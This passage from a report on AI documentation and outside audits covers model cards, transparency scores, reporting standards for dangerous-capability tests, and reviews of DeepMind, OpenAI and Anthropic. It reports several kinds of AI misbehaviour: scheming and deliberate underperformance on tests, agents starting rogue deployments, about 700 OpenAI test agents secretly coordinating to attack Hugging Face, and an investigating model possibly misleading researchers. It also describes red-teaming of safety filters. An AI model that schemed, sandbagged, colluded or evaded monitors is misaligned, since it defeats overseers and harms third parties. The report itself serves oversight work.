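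The effort of writing probably explains part of the difference. Hugging Face's training software can produce a card automatically and fill in the training settings, but under limitations it only inserts a note that more information is needed. Someone has to test the model to learn its limitations. An empty section may therefore mean that the developer knows of limitations and didn't write them down, or that it never looked for them. Many of the models were also student exercises and experiments from 2022 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about system cards from large companies.

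In the same study, the researchers wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads of those models rose moderately afterwards. This gives developers who want more downloads a reason to write detailed cards, although more downloads don't mean safer use.

Large companies also vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere began in 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of about 40 across 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the lower average doesn't measure how much any one company cut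 back. IBM's score does show that a developer can document most of what the index covers.

The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens to their models after release. The last gap is the most serious for deployers, because a developer with millions of users learns which failures are common and which safeguards people get around. If the developer doesn't share this, each deployer can learn it only from its own accidents. The index measures only public disclosure, though, and a developer may tell its paying customers more.

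### How people write and read the documents

Interviews suggest that people who write documentation leave out important details even when they are trying to be helpful. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people at a large technology company and asked them to document a dataset by answering a standard list of questions. The participants often had trouble supplying what somebody unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they didn't connect the questions with the harms the questions were meant to prevent.

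This is an example of Collins's mismatched salience in an office rather than a laboratory. The study is small and covers only datasets at one company, but a developer's staff are in much the same position when they describe a model they have worked on for a year. The study also shows that people can answer every question on a form without understanding why it was asked, and that their answers then tend to be correct but useless.

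The participants wanted documentation that fitted their existing tools and could be filled in automatically where possible. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar tool, which prompts data scientists to complete the sections of a model card, especially those on ethics, while they are still developing the model. A laboratory study found that the tool improved the documentation. Early prompts also help people record safety know-how before they forget it. A tester who raises the time limit to two hours may think of two hours as normal three months later.

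Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) observe that experts write model cards mainly for other experts, although many people who now use the models have no training in machine learning. For *Interactive Model Cards*, they interviewed 30 people and showed them ordinary cards and cards that let the reader try the model on examples. The interviews supported the interactive version for non-experts, provided that it also guided them in what to try. The stroke specialists who asked to try an AI system before using it wanted the same thing. Both findings come from interviews, and the researchers didn't measure whether readers made better decisions afterwards.

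### Reporting tests of dangerous abilities

Auditors and governments care most about a system card's tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting these tests after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It includes examples of good answers and a three-page template. Outsiders can also use the standard to grade a report.

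The standard has 28 questions in six groups. Some questions are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for AI graders. The questions focus on details that developers often omit and that can change what a score means.

| Question for the developer | What a reader can't tell without the answer |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model did you test? | Whether the result applies to the released model |
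| Which safeguards were active, and how did you adapt the test to them? | Whether a low score reflects ignorance or refusal |
| How did you elicit the model's abilities? | Whether a stronger effort would have raised the score |
| How many questions and runs were there, and how much did scores vary? | Whether a difference between two models could be chance |
| Who were the people you compared the model with? | Whether "above human average" means above students or above specialists |
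| What result would have ruled a danger in or out? | Whether you decided what the score meant after seeing it |
| How long did staff have to interpret the results before release? | Whether a bad result could have delayed the release |

When a report gives a model's test score but omits the number of questions, readers cannot tell how precise the score is. If a model answers 60 per cent of 50 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent. With 1,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

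McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a change that developers should report carefully. To test its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in a published benchmark on laboratory procedures with open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a question's format can determine whether a model refuses to answer, as the study of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge found. An outsider who runs the published version could therefore get a different score for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

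If an answer includes a detail that could help an attacker, the standard allows the developer to leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body. The public then learns that someone competent has seen the detail, but other auditors would have to arrange access themselves.

STREAM covers only how developers report a test. A developer could answer all 28 questions about a poor test and get a high grade, although a careful reader could then see that the test was poor. An answer about elicitation such as "We tried several prompting strategies and kept the best" describes a technique but omits the effort behind it, which Collins wanted writers to report. The testers' skill at inventing strategies is much harder to capture in a template.

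### What a better form would fix

The cheapest improvement would be to add the missing fields to the Model Documentation Form: known failures with an example of each, the main safety results with the details STREAM requires, and the safeguards the developer runs in its own service. Developers already have most of this information. Thousands of firms may build on one model, so by the break-even rule even a modest saving for each would cover the cost of writing it up.

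The standard model card on Hugging Face has a section for limitations, but about five in six cards had nothing useful there. A legal duty to fill in the section should work better than a suggestion, because a regulator can see that it is empty and ask why. It is harder for a regulator to see that a developer has left out some of the failures it knew about.

A good form can remind writers of details they take for granted, such as the time limit in a test, but its designers can include only the details they have thought of. They could learn what else readers need from the questions that firms send under the Code's 14-day rule, although the Code doesn't require anyone to collect those questions. If 40 firms ask how a model behaves in Polish, the developer should put the answer in its documents, and the AI Office could consider adding a field on languages to the form that all developers use.

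A form could make developers mark where information is missing, though it would not make them reveal what they want to keep secret. SB 53 already requires developers to mark the material they redact. At present, an auditor can't tell from a document whether the developer didn't test something, doesn't know the answer or is withholding it for security reasons. If every field offered those three choices, the auditor would know whether to negotiate for a document, run a new test or ask to work with the developer's staff.

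Forms are least useful when the answer depends on the deployer, as with the pharmacy's filter setting and its flagged customer. More detail may not help a reader with no background in testing.

A form also describes what the developer knew when it was completed. The Code requires developers to update their documentation when the information in it changes. They can email paying customers about the new version, but someone who downloaded the weights a year ago may never learn of the update.

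## Auditors working mainly from documents

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed it. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months for the whole team. They relied on what the company had published, except that Google DeepMind explained the intent behind its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on their draft near the end.

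The safety case is about scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would have to be able to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can and know at least the basics of its own situation, such as what restricts it. The company then used tests on sample tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities and so couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

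### What the reviewers could not tell

After reading the safety case, the model card and the company's safety policy, the reviewers still didn't know:

- what "the model" includes, which could be the language model alone or also its memory, its tools and the software that lets it act as an agent;
- where the company uses it, since "internal deployment" could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android;
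- how people oversee it, including who reviews its work and who can switch it off;
- what counts as severe harm;
- whether the case had supported the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only a piece of research;
- which changes to the model would make the case out of date, beyond a rough limit of four months.

These gaps affect the conclusion because an AI that can change Android's code could do far more damage than one that summarises a research team's meetings, so the evidence that it is harmless needs to be much stronger.

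The reviewers filled some of the gaps themselves. For instance, they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and they worked out for themselves how an internal AI could do harm. This had some value, because people who do their own analysis first are less likely to adopt the developer's blind spots. But it took time, and Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going on.

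### What they found anyway

The reviewers still found serious problems. Google DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and the reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, somebody had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, with no stealth involved.

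Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's update is enough to show that a disastrous change can get through ordinary checks. Both incidents were accidents, while the safety case is about deliberate harm. Still, an AI trying to get such a change through the same checks might not need exceptional stealth.

The reviewers also found that the company's support for the assumption about oversight, labelled "threat modelling and examples", was only a short paragraph comparing the AI with human employees. They judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the sample tasks, and weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use. A model that recognised the tests might deliberately do badly, and the company hadn't ruled this out.

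The reviewers could work from a document because they were checking an argument, which was already in words. Many of the problems were visible on a first reading, and team members with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering noticed more of them, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect.

Google DeepMind's unusually clear account of its reasoning, and of some of its doubts, also helped. A vaguer document would have been harder to criticise, which gives developers a reason to write vaguer ones. Barrett and colleagues themselves worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

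The reviewers' verdict is also harsher than it would be for a research paper. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they didn't know whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. That approach is a good way to counter a developer's optimism, but some of their objections might have disappeared if the company had shown them its internal files.

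### Reviewing the tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outside organisations had the equipment and expertise to run such experiments, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work.

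METR, the evaluation group that later tested Anthropic's monitoring, was one of the reviewers. It received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the data and tasks used in the retraining, and transcripts of tests. It and the other reviewers then met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications. This was far more than Google DeepMind's reviewers had, though the preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

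OpenAI limited METR's task to recommendations that concerned catastrophic risks and that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what a group with more money than OpenAI had assumed might do with them.

| What the recommendation concerned | Made | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
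| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI's own count was nine. The counts probably differ because METR considered a request about risk thresholds only partly met. That request was one of six recommendations METR had marked as urgent, and METR counted the other five as adopted.

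Several of the urgent requests were for details that OpenAI could easily write down. METR asked what money, skill and data the imagined attacker had, and the final paper defined them. METR also asked OpenAI to separate questions the model refused from questions it couldn't answer, and the paper included results for a version trained only to stop refusing. It asked for extra checks on one biology test, which mattered a great deal because an earlier OpenAI model had already beaten the experts on the other three. An earlier version of that test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models.

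These changes came from reading documents, one meeting and written follow-up. The DeepMind reviewers asked for similar details only after the safety case was out, with no agreed way of getting answers. This compares only two reviews, and OpenAI had invited suggestions while it could still change its tests. Even so, having reviewers ask questions seems to be an easy way to find out what a document has left out.

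### The thresholds nobody outside saw

OpenAI's tests were meant to show whether an attacker could bring the model up to the danger level the company calls "High". METR asked how OpenAI decides that a model has reached that level. OpenAI replied that it uses a holistic process, which considers test results, threats, safeguards and more. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning thresholds set in advance. It didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it set them.

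The two replies involve different kinds of knowledge. A registered threshold is already in writing, so OpenAI was withholding it. A holistic process may involve judgement that OpenAI's staff can't fully explain, like the decisions about which conversations to report to the police. But OpenAI could have shown an auditor the thresholds and explained how it weighs them against other evidence. Without the thresholds, METR could help OpenAI measure the danger better but couldn't check how much danger the company would accept.

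OpenAI's secrecy also affected what the public could learn. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts for pre-release assessments. The excerpts class an assessor's own work and anything an unreleased model produces as confidential, and they require written approval before publication. An auditor may therefore learn something that would help a deployer but have no right to pass it on.

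### Which of the gaps were tacit

The table sorts the gaps in both reviews. The middle column is partly guesswork because the companies explained few of their omissions. Besides tacit, overlooked and withheld, that column has categories for decisions the developer hasn't made and facts nobody knows, since a developer can't pass on either.

| Missing from the documents | Likely reason | What would fill the gap |
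|---|---|---|
| What Google DeepMind's "model" includes | Overlooked | A diagram |
| Which decision its safety case supported | Overlooked | One sentence |
| Where the company uses the model, and how people oversee it | Overlooked or withheld | A description, confidential if necessary |
| What counts as severe harm | Undecided | A decision, then a number |
| What would make the case out of date | Overlooked or undecided | A list of changes and test results |
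| The attacker's resources and the model's refusals in OpenAI's draft | Overlooked | Additions that OpenAI later made |
| OpenAI's risk thresholds | Withheld | Showing them to the auditor |
| How OpenAI weighs the thresholds against other evidence | Partly tacit | Going through past decisions together |
| Whether safe behaviour in tests means safe behaviour in use | Unknown | Research |

Only one row clearly involves tacit knowledge, and the developers could have filled most of the other gaps in writing. Auditors may need tacit knowledge more often than this suggests, because people who review documents notice missing facts more easily than missing skills. A reviewer who can't run a test won't find out that running it is harder than it looks.

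The row on severe harm is unusual. In another 2025 paper, Google DeepMind wrote that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society does, the company has to say what its own argument covers.

The problem in the last row would remain even if the developers wrote down everything they knew. According to Barrett and colleagues, engineers in other industries typically have to show that a system which could do severe harm fails with a probability of about one in a billion. To be 95 per cent confident of a failure rate below *p* from testing alone, a tester needs about 3/*p* trials in a row without a failure. A rate of one in a billion would therefore require about three billion trials, all resembling real use. Even a complete description of a few dozen tests cannot provide that assurance.

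The reviewers mostly ask developers for things a company can write down. They want to know exactly what the developer claims, for which version of the model and in what setting. They also want the developer to name the weakest parts of its argument and the evidence that would overturn it. For each test, they ask for the prompts, the tools the model had, and the pass mark with the reason for choosing it. They would like to run tests themselves, but where they can't, they ask at least for logs, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the safeguards were in place.

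If some information has to stay secret, Barrett and colleagues want the developer to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. Reviewers then wouldn't spend weeks reconstructing an analysis that the company already had.

Reviewers also have to trust that a document is true. A developer could describe an excellent monitoring system that it has switched off, and reviewers couldn't tell from the description. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much each audit relies on the company's word. Only the highest of their four levels rules out serious deception by the company, and they don't think an audit at that level is possible yet.

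### Three levels of access

Auditors who want to check a developer's claims themselves need more than documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can give them into access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

An auditor's access to a model ranges from "black-box" to "white-box". With black-box access, the auditor can send questions and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each word, and may let the auditor retrain it on chosen examples. With white-box access, the auditor can examine and change all of the model's internal signals.

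The information covers the training data, how the developer sets up the model for users, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. For safeguards, a developer might only list its filters, also report how often each one fails, or provide the filters themselves.

Time limits how much of the available material an auditor can use. An auditor with five days, for example, would get little use from a thousand pages of internal reports. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is long enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems but usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

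Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, or ALs. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, written reasoning, a version that doesn't refuse, filters on or off | Retraining on the auditor's data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | All internal signals, any method of retraining, the filters themselves |
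| Information | Instructions given to the model, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform | How the developer ran its tests, settings used in deployment | Full test reports and transcripts, contents of the training data, the filters' thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low risk | Large jumps in ability | Decisions that depend on the audit |

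The table gives AL1 and AL2 the same minimum time, although the paper describes AL2 as longer and AL1 as too short for designing new tests. The levels also cover little about access to staff, so an auditor could have everything in the last column and still have nobody to ask what an odd log entry means. By these standards, the review of gpt-oss was mixed, because METR had test transcripts, a form of AL3 access, but did not evaluate the model itself.

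More access helps auditors answer some questions more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could access, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor was.

Asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive for catching a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for another. For detecting lies by language models, access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit, and deeper access sometimes didn't help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

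A developer that won't reveal a model's internals could therefore sometimes compensate by allowing more questions, depending on what the auditor wants to know. But these artificial auditors learned from thousands of examples with known answers, and nobody has such examples for a new danger. Goyal and colleagues also didn't vary the documents an auditor received, though they suggest others could use their method to do so.

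### What the EU's Code requires

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, available online from the Future of Life Institute, sets rules for auditors' access to the most advanced models. Developers who sign the code must have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

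The Code requires that the evaluators receive "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. The information includes the instructions given to the model, relevant training data and past test results, where appropriate for the risk and the method. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. It also requires engineering support, including help to find software faults and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Underestimating a model in this way is one of the most common mistakes unskilled testers make.

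The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A developer can achieve this through "best practice", which other developers accept, the "state of the art", which goes further, or an even more innovative approach. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

The match between the access levels and the Code is the paper's own interpretation, and the paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for others. The levels are based on public reports, so developers may privately give more access than those reports show. The Code also lists internal signals among the things evaluators should get where appropriate. A regulator could therefore expect white-box access for a very risky model without treating that access as experimental.

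The disclosures required by the Code would have answered some of the questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable, how they decided to go ahead and what would invalidate that reasoning. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But they only have to publish a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

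After a release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's contracts do for unreleased models. These rules don't help people who review a developer's written argument without testing the model, as Google DeepMind's reviewers did.

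### Objections to giving auditors more

Developers worry about leaks. An auditor who studies a filter closely learns how to get past it, and word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A dishonest auditor could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues reply that the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors work through a controlled connection. It can also use accounts that expire, reading rooms for sensitive papers and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. They concede that some of the newer technical protections are still too slow and awkward to rely on at scale.

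Audits also take up staff time, and the people who could set up safe access may already be busy. The paper suggests common standards, so that each audit needs less negotiation, and one staff member to coordinate it. These would reduce administrative work, but engineers would still have to spend time on each audit because a coordinator can't answer a technical question about a failed test.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of more access might outweigh these costs, because companies already often volunteer for outside assessments. But companies have mostly volunteered for shallower access, so this is weak evidence that they would gain from deeper access.

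Auditors who work for several developers could also carry tacit knowledge from one to another without meaning to. The paper's safeguards deal with this risk less well, because they mostly control files and accounts. A confidentiality agreement can stop an auditor from repeating the settings of one company's filter, but not from using what she learned there to test the next company's filter more skilfully, which is mostly good for safety. An auditor who only reads documents probably picks up little of this skill, but one who spends weeks among a developer's engineers could pick up a lot.

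## Auditors working alongside the developer's staff

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Testers from these bodies had spent months looking for ways past the companies' safeguards, and had much more help than a reviewer of documents gets.

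According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. They also had several versions of the models, ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic gave them documents on the safeguards' design, known flaws and detailed rules on what to block. It also let them see the scores the filters gave each attempt.

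These scores give a tester quick feedback. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores above 50 out of 100, and three attempts score 98, 90 and 60. Without the scores, the tester would know only that the filter blocked all three, not that the third came close to getting through.

During the busiest periods the two sides were in touch daily and held frequent technical sessions. One finding led Anthropic to redesign the structure of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. Anthropic concludes that single evaluations are useful, but that sustained work lets outsiders learn the system in depth and find more complex flaws. The claim is plausible, but the company gives no figures for how the findings changed over time. Later findings would also tend to be more complex even if the testers' skill had stayed the same, because Anthropic had already fixed the simpler flaws.

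OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement. From May 2025, UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, using unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed and OpenAI's internal policy guidance. AISI could also read the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately, and built special configurations in response to AISI's results. Staff from both organisations met about once a week.

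AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its filters. By OpenAI's account, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a new general attack set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished it.

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online for its users. It first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then analysed them further and found that they were serious. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of learning of them. CAISI's staff had to decide whether a disappointing result deserved more work, a kind of decision that AI research agents handle badly. They could do this because they already knew both conventional computer security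 and AI, so in this case know-how passed from the auditor to the developer.

Little of what the companies say they handed over was tacit. The design documents, the rules and the scores already existed as text or data, and the companies withheld them from the public because publishing them would help attackers. The special configurations needed technical assistance, since OpenAI's engineers couldn't have prepared them before seeing AISI's results. Participants may also have shared tacit knowledge in the meetings, but neither company describes what anyone learned.

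Both accounts are also companies' descriptions of their own successes, which the governments confirmed only briefly. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledges the non-public tools and safeguard details the institute received, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, mentions concrete security improvements. Neither government statement measures how much the contact with staff contributed.

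### Inside four companies

System cards usually accompany a release, so they reveal little about the models a company is using internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

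METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without explanation before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left.

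During METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, the researcher also had the company's staff on hand.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had planned to spend two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

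The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts of the agents' work. On the second visit OpenAI said it had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample tends to leave out agents that joined the discussion but not the attack. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The team then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They estimated from this check that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

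OpenAI could have explained in one sentence how the first sample was chosen, but didn't. The researchers who ran the search may have left this out because they didn't realise how much it mattered to outsiders. The team also thought that a word that kept turning up in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

OpenAI's staff also helped in ways that a document could hardly have anticipated. The company's filters for hacking had been interfering with the analysis, so it gave the team a model without them. When the team devised a method for estimating when each action took place, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions to check it against. Nine researchers also answered questions in some depth. Staff could have given most of this technical help by telephone, provided OpenAI was willing to let the files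 leave the building.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but over the six days they used roughly $400,000 of free computing, or about $22,000 per investigator per day. They needed it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read even a one-million-token transcript, which is roughly 750,000 words. At that length, reading all 1,300 or so transcripts that the team had by the end would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

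The team had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a lot of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. So the visits gave them access to experts and files, but they still had too few people with good judgement to read the material.

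The investigation was also narrow. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. They did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The team couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers had no access either.

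Critics objected that three people were too few and that the agreed dates left out serious activity before and after the attack. They also disliked the use of a model to investigate an incident it had taken part in. Some still preferred the result to having only OpenAI's version. The criticism of the scope is the strongest, because a small team can hire help, but even skilled investigators cannot answer questions that the agreement excludes.

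### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its longest published stay with a developer, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about six person-months, compared with four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

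*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code people and AI agents had written. METR interviewed about 15 people, but not about the most sensitive topics. It also met frequently with the two researchers it believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. They collected data, ran analyses and commented on METR's work, which took time away from their own.

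METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information arrived. An auditor who had seen only the first batch of files might have reached a different conclusion.

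Some of the uncertainty had nothing to do with access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. The evaluators could not have learned the right interpretation from those researchers, even with another month working beside them.

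METR could also compare the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic had completed in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

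METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Knowledge had been withheld from the public version, and anyone with both versions could have seen the difference.

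METR then had to tell the public what it had learned. It gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second evaluator that could review them in confidence and say whether it agrees with METR.

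The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which they can't examine. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, had warned about this some weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). The essay argues that the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so it can't develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't check. An accountant can sign off a company's books without publishing every receipt because other accountants know the rules being applied. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and other researchers need to see the evidence to help write them.

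### Files and people arrived together

None of these cases shows how much the auditors gained from working with staff, because they also got confidential files. The tasks also differed too much to compare, since finding a hole in a filter, reconstructing an incident and estimating the speed of research call for different skills. The companies chose whom to invite, and they had more reason to publicise the collaborations that went well.

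METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report come closest to a comparison of reviewing with and without extra access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal document alone, while their colleagues reviewed another section with extra data and interviews. The two reviews came out 16 days apart. But the sections covered different risks, so a difference between the reviews could be due to the subject rather than the access.

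The redactions did differ sharply. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the acceleration assessment but removed nothing from the document-only review, which it could have vetoed. The difference in subject may also explain this, but auditors who see more secrets generally have more they can't publish. Deeper access can therefore improve an auditor's conclusions but make them harder for the public to check.

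Auditors could learn more about the value of contact with the developer's staff without running a formal experiment. They could write down their conclusions from the files before meeting anyone, then record each later change and whether a new file, an answer or a demonstration caused it. The team at OpenAI had some of the material for such a log, because it wrote a first and a second report between its visits. A log would show, for example, whether a researcher explained the agent's name to the auditors or they worked it out from the larger set of transcripts.

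### Few auditors, and a missed release

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own risk assessment teams, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed this but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, two-person security audits find real problems in the areas the auditors have time to reach but leave the rest unexamined.

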